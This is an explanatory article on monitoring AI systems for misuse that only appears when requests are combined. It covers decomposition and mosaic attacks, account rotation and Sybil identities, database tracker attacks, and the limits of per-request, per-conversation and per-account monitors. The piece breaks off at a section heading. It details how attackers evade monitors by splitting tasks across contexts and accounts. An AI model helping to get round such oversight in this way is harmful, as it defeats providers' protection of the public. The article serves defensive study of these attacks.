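# Aggregate monitoring of AI systems for harm that appears only in combination

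## Harm that appears only in combination, and how much a monitor can see

Aggregate monitoring means judging a set of interactions with an AI system, or a set of training samples, together to find misuse that no single item reveals. Pointwise screening means judging each message, answer or training sample alone. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use pointwise screening to refuse openly harmful requests. Pointwise screening works poorly against decomposition, in which someone splits a harmful task into parts that are each acceptable and then combines the results. Researchers and AI companies have therefore built monitors that examine whole conversations, accounts, groups of accounts and datasets.

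OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a suspected employment fraud in which the operators of a number of ChatGPT accounts apparently applied for remote jobs under invented identities. They asked for résumés, online profiles and cover letters, often tailored to a particular job listing, and created further personas to vouch for the invented applicants. They seem to have used ChatGPT during interviews to answer technical and behavioural questions, and after apparently getting a job they asked for help with code, troubleshooting and messages to colleagues. Honest applicants and employees ask for the same things every day, but together these requests supported a false identity. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts. It could not determine where the operators were, and said only that the activity was consistent with a scheme that Microsoft and Google had described as potentially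 connected to North Korea.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* as an example of misuse that a provider can find only by reasoning over many sequences of requests. This simplifies OpenAI's own account a little. The operators also asked for cover stories to explain why an employee avoided video calls or logged in from an unauthorised country, and a pointwise screen might well have caught those requests, though it would be unlikely to have caught the ones for cover letters. OpenAI's follow-up on similar campaigns, *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), adds that using AI at every step probably made the operators more efficient but also increased their exposure, since each step gave the company more evidence to connect.

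### A formal definition

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state the idea in symbols. Let h be a harmful goal and let q₁ to qₖ be the requests that a user sends. The requests form a decomposition attack when

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, while qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

Here ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". The requests together are enough to accomplish h, but no single request is. In the employment case, h is holding a remote job under a false identity, and one of the requests qᵢ is for a cover letter.

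This definition covers only sufficiency. A request can fall short of h and still look suspicious, as the cover stories did. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set stricter conditions for their benchmark tasks. The AI service must refuse the goal when someone asks for it directly, and the attacker's own weaker model must be unable to reach it unaided. Each part, seen alone, must also be a request that a screen should allow.

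They also define "enough" precisely. Each task h has a set of required operations, I_h, where an operation is one piece of functionality with its own automatic test. Each answer the service releases adds the operations it supplies to the attacker's store, and the attack succeeds exactly when the store contains all of I_h. The order of the answers and the accounts that received them don't matter. A defender can defeat the attack by withholding any one required operation, unless the attacker can get it by asking again.

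### Why a better classifier is not enough

A better classifier for sorting single requests into harmful and harmless would not solve this problem, because innocent users send the same requests as attackers. An innocent user's request for help that an attack also needs is a matched benign request. A pointwise screen receives only the text of one request and blocks it with some probability p. Since p is the same for identical text, the screen blocks the attacker and the innocent user equally often. More training does not help, because the text does not reveal what the sender will do with the answer.

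Such a screen can still hinder attacks, but it also blocks innocent people. Suppose an attack needs four answers, about the average in the benchmark that Sun and colleagues built from 91 tasks. Suppose also that the screen blocks each request independently with probability p and the attacker never retries. The whole attack then succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁴. If p is 1%, about 96% of attacks succeed. To stop half of them, the screen has to block about 16% of these requests, including 16% of those made by innocent people.

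Real classifiers often do somewhat better than this, because attackers' requests are seldom worded exactly like anyone else's. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a screening model, on single prompts. Some prompts were parts of dangerous questions that leading models refuse, and others were parts of questions that the models answer. They measured AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard reached 0.60 on the decomposed questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering a forbidden question. Training on examples of the same attacks raised the figures to 0.76 and 0.89. However, the harmless prompts in this test came from different questions, which gave the classifier differences to learn. If the harmful and harmless prompts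 had been identical, the AUC would have been 0.5 even after training.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of threat activity in the company's traffic falls in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI therefore looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions.

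### Five spans

How much of a pattern a monitor can find depends on how much it reads at once. At the narrowest span, a single message, it detects overt requests for prohibited help and can refuse them before any answer goes out, but it misses every relation between requests.

A monitor that sees a whole conversation can detect requests that build on each other. A sequential monitor does this by rereading the growing conversation at each step, but a user can evade it by opening a new conversation for each part of a harmful task. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Their monitor, tuned to raise few false alarms, caught essentially every attack that kept all its parts in one context. When the parts ran in separate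 contexts, as if from separate accounts, the same monitor caught only about 20% of attacks. The researchers built both kinds of attack themselves and used cybersecurity exercises, so the exact figures may not apply to other misuse.

The next span is one account. Monitoring it requires a stateful monitor, which stores evidence from earlier items and uses it to judge later ones. This reveals a user who returns on another day for the next part. However, an attacker can hide a few relevant requests in a long history of hundreds of innocent ones. An account also does not always correspond to one person. In a surveillance case from the February 2025 report, OpenAI believed that several operators may have shared one account, and one person can also open several. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 benchmark that attackers may rotate accounts, but note that this takes effort and may leave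 detectable traces.

A cross-account monitor combines evidence from different user accounts, so it can detect coordinated activity. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. That prompt seems harmless on its own, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Even a monitor that covers every account at one company misses what people do elsewhere, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation.

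To catch combined harm in training data, a monitor needs to see the whole dataset. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data the customer supplies. A customer could submit thousands of samples that each pass inspection but together train the model to behave harmfully. Reading the whole set reveals proportions, repetitions and shared features that no single sample shows. However, the harm lies in what the model does after training, and the data alone may not be enough to predict that.

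### Linking and judging

To assess more than one item at a time, an aggregate monitor has to find the items that belong together and then decide what they amount to. Finding them requires linkage, which means knowing which requests come from, or serve, the same person or group. Requests within a conversation are already linked, and requests from the same account are almost as easy to link. Across accounts, the monitor has to infer which requests belong together.

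The 2026 system of Brown and colleagues links related contexts and judges them in separate steps. To link them, software turns each agent's context into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that texts with similar content lie close together. It then adds the context to the cluster with the nearest centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. When a cluster contains enough suspicious material, or the new request looks suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related contexts together and judges whether they form one attack.

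Similar content is an imperfect sign of common purpose. Brown and colleagues argue that the parts of an attack share subtle features that come from its objective, even when the attacker disguises each part. This is plausible for the cybersecurity tasks they studied, but less obvious for the job fraud, where a cover letter and a question about code have little content in common. Cover letters from a thousand honest applicants, however, would closely resemble one another. Investigators therefore also use other evidence. In the distillation case, Anthropic relied on network addresses and request metadata, and for one laboratory it also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

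Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor can miss an attack if it splits the requests across several groups, and can mistake innocent requests for a plot if it links those of unrelated people. Judging can go wrong even when the linking is perfect. A real job applicant also asks for a résumé, a cover letter and help with interview answers, so the judge needs some further sign, such as a second identity in the same account, to treat the set as suspicious.

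### Blocking in real time and detection afterwards

A monitor that blocks in real time must decide before the answer goes out, and early in an attack it has little evidence. Pramod and colleagues illustrate the timing with a simulated agent that drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be premature and would disrupt the agent's work needlessly. A flag at message 25 would leave time to prevent the theft. By message 71, the data has been sent and nobody can recall it.

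Investigators have more evidence when they look for harm afterwards, because they can read the completed set of requests and follow outside leads. For example, a tip from Meta led OpenAI to ban a cluster of accounts possibly connected to an online scam. The job-application bans and the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 are also cases of detection afterwards, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The weakness of detecting harm afterwards is that the attacker already has the earlier answers.

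The distinction between the two is not always clear. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. A newer service, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, looks for misuse across multiple requests from a business customer. Anthropic opened it as a public beta on 23 November 2026 (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). When the system flags a risk, it creates a case file and the customer's own security team reviews the flagged transcripts, so how much harm the review prevents depends on how quickly the team reads the file.

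### Counting hits and false alarms

Recall is the share of real attacks that a monitor catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and the base rate is the share of all traffic or data that is really part of an attack. Take an invented service with 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' accounts | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
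| Harmless accounts | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Of 10,000 accounts, 100 (1%) are involved in attacks. The monitor flags 80 of these, a recall of 80%, along with 99 of the 9,900 innocent accounts, a false-positive rate of 1%. More than half of the 179 flagged accounts are therefore innocent, and that proportion grows as attacks become rarer.

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. Researchers also set different limits on that rate and count different things. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%, which would permit up to 990 false alarms in the table. In their 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues count an entire campaign as caught if the monitor refuses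 at least one harmful request in it, but they count false positives by conversation.

Sun and colleagues allow a monitor to block at most 1% of matched benign requests, which seek the same help an attacker needs, and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Matched requests need a separate limit because they are usually a small part of all traffic. A monitor that allows nearly all unrelated requests can have a low overall false-positive rate even if it refuses a large share of the matched ones.

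## Before language models: databases, network intrusion and query histories

Database designers encountered combined harm decades before language models existed. A statistical database, such as a census file or a hospital's records, answers questions about groups while keeping facts about individuals confidential. Suppose a company's database gives out total salaries but never one person's salary. A user asks for the total pay of 50 employees and gets 3,000,000, then asks for the total pay of 49 of them and gets 2,940,000. Neither total reveals anyone's salary on its own, but subtracting one from the other shows that the remaining employee earns 60,000. Computer scientists call this differencing, and it fits the formal definition of a decomposition attack, where h is learning one person's pay.

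Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even a harmless-looking total contains traces of the data behind it, so someone who correlates enough totals can infer sensitive facts about one person.

### Why a minimum group size fails

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that a user can almost always get around a database's limits on the size of the groups it will answer questions about. Many designers had believed that a database would be safe if it refused questions about very small groups. If a database of n people refuses questions about groups smaller than k, it must also refuse questions about groups larger than n − k, because a user could subtract a large group's total from the total for everyone and get the total for the few people left out.

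In one example, an imaginary university department has 12 people and k = 2, so the database only answers questions about groups of 2 to 10. Someone wants to find Dodd's salary and knows that she is the only woman among the computer science professors. The database does not return the total salary for that group because it has only one member. It does return the totals for all five women ($90,000) and for the four women who are not computer science professors ($75,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

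That method needs a new pair of questions for every target. A general tracker works for everyone in the database and requires no prior knowledge of any of them. It is any group T with at least 2k and at most n − 2k members. If C is a group too small to ask about, and Q is the total for the whole database, then

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − Q.

Both groups on the right are large enough for the database to answer queries about them. Together they count everyone outside C once and everyone inside C twice, so subtracting Q leaves the total for C. If T is the men in the department, the sum for Dodd is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000, again $15,000.

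General trackers are common, and Denning and colleagues concluded that "compromise is straightforward and cheap." They proved that a database with at least 4k people has a general tracker whenever those people fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. They also cite Schlörer's result that if all the values in each category are equally likely, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so a questioner can find one by guessing. Raising k does not help much. A related method that uses a pair of groups can still work when the database refuses two-thirds of all group sizes, and by then the database is of little use to honest researchers. Diversity among the people in a database makes it more interesting to study but also more likely to have a tracker.

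### Auditing a history of answers

A minimum group size is a form of pointwise screening because it is applied to each question without regard to earlier ones. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) observed in *Secure Databases* that even the more sophisticated access controls of their day did not account for the history of information already given out. The obvious improvement, called query auditing, is to store that history and check whether a new answer would complete a disclosure. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which looks for breaches in a finished collection of answers, from online auditing, which decides about each question as it arrives.

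For totals of ordinary numbers, auditing is a matter of school algebra. Every answered question is an equation, every salary is an unknown, and the auditor checks whether the equations fix any one unknown. Yes-or-no facts are harder. Let a, b, c and d each be 1 if a patient has a certain disease and 0 if not, and suppose a hospital database has given three answers:

a + b = 1, b + c = 1, a + c + d = 1.

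No single answer identifies a sick patient, but the answers together do. The first two equations mean that a and c are equal, so the third becomes 2a + d = 1. Since a can only be 0 or 1, it must be 0. Patients b and d therefore have the disease, and a and c do not. If the unknowns could be any numbers, the same equations would not determine any of the four, so an auditor who relied on ordinary algebra would miss this disclosure.

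Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, in *Auditing Boolean Attributes* (2003), proved that the general auditing problem for yes-or-no facts is coNP-complete. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time, and most believe that none exists. The result concerns the worst case, and an auditor can check some restricted kinds of question quickly. But judging a set of answers can be intractable even though the auditor has the complete record and an exact definition of harm, which is that the answers determine somebody's value. A monitor of AI traffic lacks both advantages.

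Refusing to answer can also reveal information, a problem Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim identified in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Suppose a user asks for the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cara and learns that it is 60,000. The user then asks for the highest salary between Ann and Ben. If that is also 60,000, the auditor can answer, since Cara might earn any amount up to 60,000. If it is lower, the answer would show that Cara earns 60,000, so the auditor refuses. But the user can follow the same reasoning and work out Cara's salary from the refusal.

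Kenthapadi and colleagues' solution is a simulatable auditor, which decides whether to refuse a new question using only that question and the questions and answers the user has already seen. It doesn't use the true answer to the new question, so the user could have predicted any refusal and learns nothing from it. However, the auditor has to refuse the question about Ann and Ben every time, even when the answer would have been harmless.

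A database can also add random errors, or noise, to its answers. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 how much noise is needed to protect privacy. A database that allows a number of questions proportional to its size needs so much noise that it becomes almost useless, according to Dwork and Nissim's summary of the result in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*. In Dinur and Nissim's model, each person has a secret 0 or 1, and the user asks for the totals of chosen groups. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, the user can reconstruct nearly the whole database, because any guess that is wrong about many people will disagree noticeably with some of the answers. In a database of 10,000 people the square root is 100, so an error of two or three people per answer offers little protection against a user who asks many questions.

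This work led to differential privacy, which Microsoft's *database privacy* project page describes as making a system behave in essentially the same way whatever any one individual does. Differential privacy limits what all the answers together can reveal, without an auditor having to guess what a questioner is trying to find out. An AI company can't easily copy this approach, because a researcher may still be able to use a total that is off by a hundred, but an honest customer can't use a program with random errors in it.

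### Rare attacks and false alarms

Network defenders had a different problem, which was that almost all the activity they monitored was innocent. An intrusion detection system reads records of users' actions and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how many of those alarms would be real.

Let I mean that an item belongs to an attack and A that it sets off an alarm. Then P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is the recall and P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

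P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)].

Suppose that 10 items in a million belong to attacks, and that the detector has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a million items, it would raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Perfect recall would hardly change this, since it would add only a tenth of a true alarm on average. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and about one alarm in eleven would be real.

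Axelsson's example is a small office network with a couple of dozen users, which produces a million records a day. Lacking good measurements, he assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, but the false-positive rate is the limiting factor in detecting any rare attack.

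He also asked how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. A few detectors in published tests came close to meeting his requirement. Several others had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so that between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. In the largest of these tests, recall also fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

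Axelsson admitted that he had "somewhat skirted" what he called the unit of analysis problem, the question of how much data a detector must examine before it can find an intrusion or be said to have missed one. He fixed the unit at ten records. The choice of unit matters a great deal in aggregate monitoring. Suppose the million items come from 10,000 accounts with 100 items each, and all ten attack items come from one account. A monitor that judges accounts, with the same 1% false-positive rate, raises about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. About one alarm in a hundred is then real, ten times the proportion when it judges items. However, an account with 100 items has 100 chances to look suspicious, so keeping the rate at 1% per account is harder than keeping it at 1% per item.

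*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that hackers are such a small share of users that someone flagged by a good detector may still be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless, so the paper proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding.

Waiting helps if more evidence arrives in the meantime. If 10 of a million users are attackers and the detector has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, a user flagged once has about a 0.1% chance of being an attacker. If the user's next item is also flagged, the chance rises to about 9%, and after a third flag in a row it is about 91%. Combining flags can thus make a weak detector strong, provided that an innocent user's false alarms are independent of one another, which they often aren't. A computer security teacher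 may set off the same alarm every day for the same innocent reason, so the hundredth flag adds little to the evidence from the first.

### Finding the right set

In that calculation, the items were already grouped by user. When the monitor also has to work out which items belong together, it has far more combinations to consider. For example, 10,000 items contain about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ different sets of five, and a computer that checked a billion sets every second would take about 26 years to check them all. False alarms are a bigger problem than speed, because a judge that wrongly flagged only one set in a billion would still produce more than 800 million of them. Every practical monitor therefore examines a tiny selection of the possible sets, such as items from one account or items that software has clustered by content, and it misses any attack whose items are split between those sets.

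Putting too many items into a set also hides an attack. Suppose a monitor gives each item an independent suspicion score with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless items average 0 and attack items average 0.5, a difference far too small to identify any single attack item. The expected sum of 16 attack scores is then 8. The standard deviation of a sum of independent scores grows with the square root of their number, so here it is 4, and the expected sum is 2 standard deviations above that of 16 harmless items.

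If the monitor mixes those 16 items with 1,000 unrelated ones, the expected sum is still 8, but the standard deviation rises to √1,016, or about 32. The attack then stands out by only 0.25 standard deviations. With m attack items among u unrelated ones, the attack stands out by 0.5m ÷ √(m + u) standard deviations. With 1,000 unrelated items, it would take about 135 attack items to stand out by 2 standard deviations again.

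The table shows the resulting recall if scores follow a bell curve and the operator accepts a false-positive rate of about 2.3% per item or per set, depending on which the monitor judges.

| What the monitor judges | Standard deviations above normal | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One attack item | 0.5 | about 7% |
| 4 attack items | 1 | about 16% |
| 16 attack items | 2 | 50% |
| 16 attack items and 1,000 unrelated ones | 0.25 | about 4% |

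Reading all 1,016 items together gives lower recall than reading one item alone, so a badly chosen set can be worse than no set. Splitting the attack into groups of four also loses most of the benefit.

Real scores are seldom independent, because the subject a person writes about may raise all of their scores. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum for 16 items rises from 4 to about 6.3, and the attack stands out by 1.3 standard deviations instead of 2. But adding up scores is a crude way to judge a set. A monitor that checks whether one answer supplies what another lacks could detect an attack among many unrelated items, even if the sum looked ordinary.

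### One person with many accounts

The simplest way to choose a set is to take everything from one account, but this fails if one person can open as many accounts as they like. Douceur studied this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which concerns peer-to-peer systems, where strangers' computers share work without a central operator. These systems often store a file on several computers so that one bad computer cannot destroy it. If one attacker pretends to be all of those computers, the copies offer no protection. Douceur called this a Sybil attack and showed that, without a central authority, it is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

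In his model, a participant without such an authority can test a newcomer directly or rely on others to vouch for it. A direct test has to be a task that one computer could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Even then, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. Unless everyone takes the test at the same time, the attacker can pass as an unlimited number of participants by reusing the same computer to take the test under one name after another.

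Letting existing members vouch for new identities is no safer. If the system accepts any identity that q existing members support, attackers who hold q identities can approve an unlimited number of new ones. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the weakest computer can gain several identities by passing the tests of separate groups in turn. Douceur argued that a large system could not realistically meet the conditions for safety, which include nearly equal resources for all participants and tests coordinated across the whole system.

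An AI company is in a better position because it is the central authority for its own accounts. It can ask for a telephone number, a payment card or a passport. But a telephone number only shows that some telephone company issued it, and Douceur warned that systems relying on such outside checks can lose their protection when the outsider changes its rules. His example was a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which a proposed privacy feature would have made much less reliable. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation case indicate that controlling registration doesn't prevent the problem in practice. Separate companies usually have no common authority, which is closer to the situation Douceur analysed.

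Even perfect identification would solve only part of the linkage problem, because different people might still be working together. A database auditor can guard against this by treating all users as one questioner, but it will then refuse some honest users because of what strangers asked. To do the same, an AI service with millions of users would have to judge nearly everything as a single set, in which unrelated activity would dilute the signs of a harmful combination.

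### Query histories for image classifiers

From 2018, researchers applied the idea of a query history to machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. One concern was that someone could send a classifier many images, record its answers and use them to train an imitation. *PRADA* (2018) introduced a detector that measures how far each new query lies from earlier ones. The method is based on the assumption that these distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary users. The detector uses a standard statistical check, the Shapiro–Wilk test, to raise an alarm when a user's distances depart too far from that shape.

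The assumption works well for some attacks. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that some attacks combine natural images with artificial ones made from them, and the mixture distorts the distances. The test can therefore detect these attacks even when no single image looks strange. However, the assumption depends on what honest traffic looks like, and *PRADA* acknowledges that this varies with how the model is used. For example, a shop's product photographs and a hospital's scans would produce different distances.

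Another concern was adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. An attacker who can't see inside the model can find one by trial and error, sending many slightly different versions of the same picture and watching how the answers change. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting and stopping this search before it succeeded. Their detector stores each account's queries and flags the account if a new image is too similar, on average, to the k stored images nearest to it. An honest user might send two photographs of the same cat, but is unlikely to send hundreds that differ only by a faint pattern.

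The choice of k sets how soon the detector can act. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which considers the same method against people who repurpose a model for their own task, notes that the detector starts checking only once it has stored k queries. It can therefore raise at most one alarm in every k + 1 queries. A larger k provides more evidence for each alarm but gives the attacker more answers before the first one. Chen and colleagues also made clear that a query monitor cannot detect attackers who prepare the altered image entirely offline, without querying the target.

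Comparing every new image with a long history takes time and storage. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced a system that reduces each image to a fingerprint, a small set of codes computed from its parts. Nearly identical images share many codes, so the system can find matches quickly without comparing whole images. In its developers' tests, it often detected an attack after a handful of queries, well before the several thousand the attack needed to succeed. They also tested it against idealised attackers who know exactly how to improve the image at every step and so need far fewer queries. Blacklight detected 100% of the attacks that imitated one standard method and 81% of those that imitated another. It caught a larger share of queries than the 2019 detector and performed better against attackers who persisted after detection.

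Later work found weaknesses in all of these defences. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA misses newer kinds of copying. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some attacks get past Blacklight and that attackers can defeat checks on a single account by using several. It also warns of false alarms, such as when a security camera pointed at an empty corridor sends one nearly identical picture after another and a detector that looks for similar queries flags its owner as an attacker.

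One alternative is to ignore similarity and count how often an account sends images that the classifier scores as almost equally likely to belong to two categories. Attackers often search near the boundary between categories, because a tiny change to an image there is enough to alter the classifier's answer. But an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably close to a working adversarial example, so the alarm may come late.

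The similarity-based detectors could work because trial and error forces an attacker to send nearly the same query repeatedly, but someone who splits a task across requests to a language model does not have to send similar requests.

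## 2023 to 2024: the problem is defined for language models

In 2023, most researchers and companies treated a language model as safe if each of its answers was acceptable. Companies trained models to refuse harmful requests and added filters to catch what got through. Testers reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gave an openly forbidden answer. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) states this standard formally in order to argue against it. Under this standard, an attacker scores 1 if an answer is in a set of forbidden answers and 0 otherwise, and a model is secure only if every possible request and answer scores 0.

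In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to produce it. For most other misuse, the harm depends on context, and they argue that the main defences must lie outside the model.

### The argument against filtering single answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that filtering individual answers cannot rule out harmful combinations. Let P be the set of texts that a provider permits. A filter passes any text in P and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Now let w be a forbidden text, such as the code of a malicious program, made of pieces e₁ to eₙ that fit together according to a structure S:

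w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

If every piece of the forbidden text w belongs to the permitted set P, a user can request each one in a new conversation and assemble w afterwards, even though the filter has made no mistake. Forbidding the pieces as well does not solve the problem, because any text can be broken into smaller pieces, down to single letters, which a useful model must be able to write. The paper calls such requests mosaic prompts and credits Isaac Asimov with a similar idea. In his fiction, several robots that may not harm people each perform a seemingly innocent act and together poison someone.

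In the worst case, even a filter that permits only two different texts is too permissive, because each choice between them conveys one bit and enough bits can convey any answer. This works only if the requests themselves are barely screened and the model reliably follows complicated instructions. According to the paper, GPT-4 probably could not do so.

The general argument also assumes that the user knows the structure S, or learns it from the model, and knows which pieces to request. The pieces must supply something the user lacks. Letters of the alphabet do not, since anyone who knows how to arrange them into w already has w. Each piece must also come from a separate context, so that the filter has no access to the others.

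That last assumption holds for pointwise screening but not for a monitor that links a user's conversations. The paper recommends treating misuse as a computer security problem, and mentions user monitoring and access controls among the standard tools. It predicts that mosaic prompts would still defeat "global" filters, which judge requests and answers together. This is reasonable for a filter that examines one conversation at a time, but it does not follow for a monitor that stores and connects many conversations.

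A provider could avoid the problem by allowing only requests and answers from an approved list and checking every combination of them. But there would usually be far too many combinations to check, and a model restricted to such a list would be little more than a lookup table.

*LLM Censorship* also contains a proof about disguised answers that applies even to a single request. If a model can encode its answers in any reversible way a user specifies, any harmless-looking text might be a forbidden answer in code. A filter that judges answers only by their meaning must therefore permit everything or nothing. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) later proved a related result about requests in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under assumptions from cryptography, no efficient filter for some language models can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Both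 results concern the worst case, and neither gives a filter's error rate in ordinary use.

### Measuring what an attacker learns

The mosaic argument shows that acceptable answers can add up to a forbidden one, but not how much each answer contributes. The 2024 theory of Glukhov and colleagues measures this contribution by changing what counts as success for an attacker. Whereas a jailbreaker tries to extract a particular forbidden answer, an inferential adversary tries to become more certain of a dangerous conclusion, and can do so without receiving any forbidden answer.

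Let q be the harmful question that the attacker wants to answer, and let a be the correct answer, which the attacker should not learn. Before using the model, the attacker gives a the probability p(a | q). The attacker then puts k other questions to the model and keeps a record, h, of the questions and answers. Afterwards, the attacker gives a the probability p(a | h, q). The impermissible information leakage, in bits, is

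p(a | h, q) × log₂[p(a | h, q) ÷ p(a | q)].

The logarithm counts doublings, so a probability that doubles contributes one bit before the multiplication. Multiplying by the final probability gives more weight to conclusions the attacker ends up believing. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, or about 3.2 bits. After the multiplication, the leakage is about 2.9 bits in the first case and 0.03 bits in the second, where the attacker still thinks the conclusion is almost certainly wrong.

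The measure adds up the leakage for every answer in A_q, the set of answers that would count as dangerous knowledge. An attacker's growing confidence in an answer outside A_q does not count, so a model that convinces an attacker of something harmless has not failed.

The conference version, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025), tested the idea with small language models as attackers, which could ask a much larger model protected by filters up to six questions. The test questions came from a pool of 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that screening models had flagged as unsafe. Splitting the questions gave the attackers more information on average than a standard jailbreak method and triggered the filters less often. In the 2024 version of the experiment, which used fewer questions, decomposition attacks triggered an average of 0.03 to 0.34 flags each,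 so many triggered none.

These were still guesses on a test, and the experts who compiled it did not consider its questions explicitly dangerous. Decomposition also failed when the attacking model left necessary context out of its questions, or when the original question asked for a single fact that nobody could work out from other facts.

### A limit on total leakage

A defence against an inferential adversary has to limit what all the answers reveal together. Let p be the attacker's starting belief and Hᵏ the range of records that k questions might produce, with their probabilities. The expected leakage, I(p; Hᵏ), is the average over those records. Glukhov and colleagues require that

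I(p; Hᵏ) ≤ ε

for every choice of k questions and every belief p in Φ, where ε is the largest leakage the provider will accept and Φ is the collection of starting beliefs that attackers might hold.

Checking every set of k questions quickly becomes impractical, so the theory also considers a defence that limits each answer separately. If no single answer has an expected leakage above ε, then

I(p; Hᵏ) ≤ kε + D.

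D is a sum with one term for each answer after the first. Each term measures how much that answer depends on the earlier ones, given the attacker's belief. D is zero if the model's outputs are independent in this sense, or if they are deterministic, for example if there is one true answer and every output follows from it by a fixed rule.

Suppose a harmful question has eight possible answers, all equally likely to the attacker. Identifying the correct one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the provider limits each response to 0.1 bit and D is zero, the theorem's upper bound on the total leak from 30 responses is 30 × 0.1 = 3 bits, enough to identify the correct answer. Responses that repeat one another leak less in total, while a positive D would raise the bound above 3 bits. To guarantee a total of at most 0.1 bit over 30 responses, even with D at zero, the provider would have to limit each response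 to 1/300 of a bit.

The addition is valid for expected leakage, which averages over the eight options that could be true, but not for the scores from a single conversation. If three answers cut the options from eight to four, then to two and then to one, the steps score 0.25, 0.5 and 1 bit, which add up to 1.75 bits, but the formula gives 3 bits for the whole change from eight options to one.

The per-answer limit cannot depend on earlier answers, because the theory assumes that the attacker can open a new context for every question. A monitor that linked the questions could in principle directly limit the total information revealed, much as a query auditor does for a database. It would still need to estimate what each answer reveals to someone whose goal and existing knowledge are unknown.

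### What the limit costs honest users

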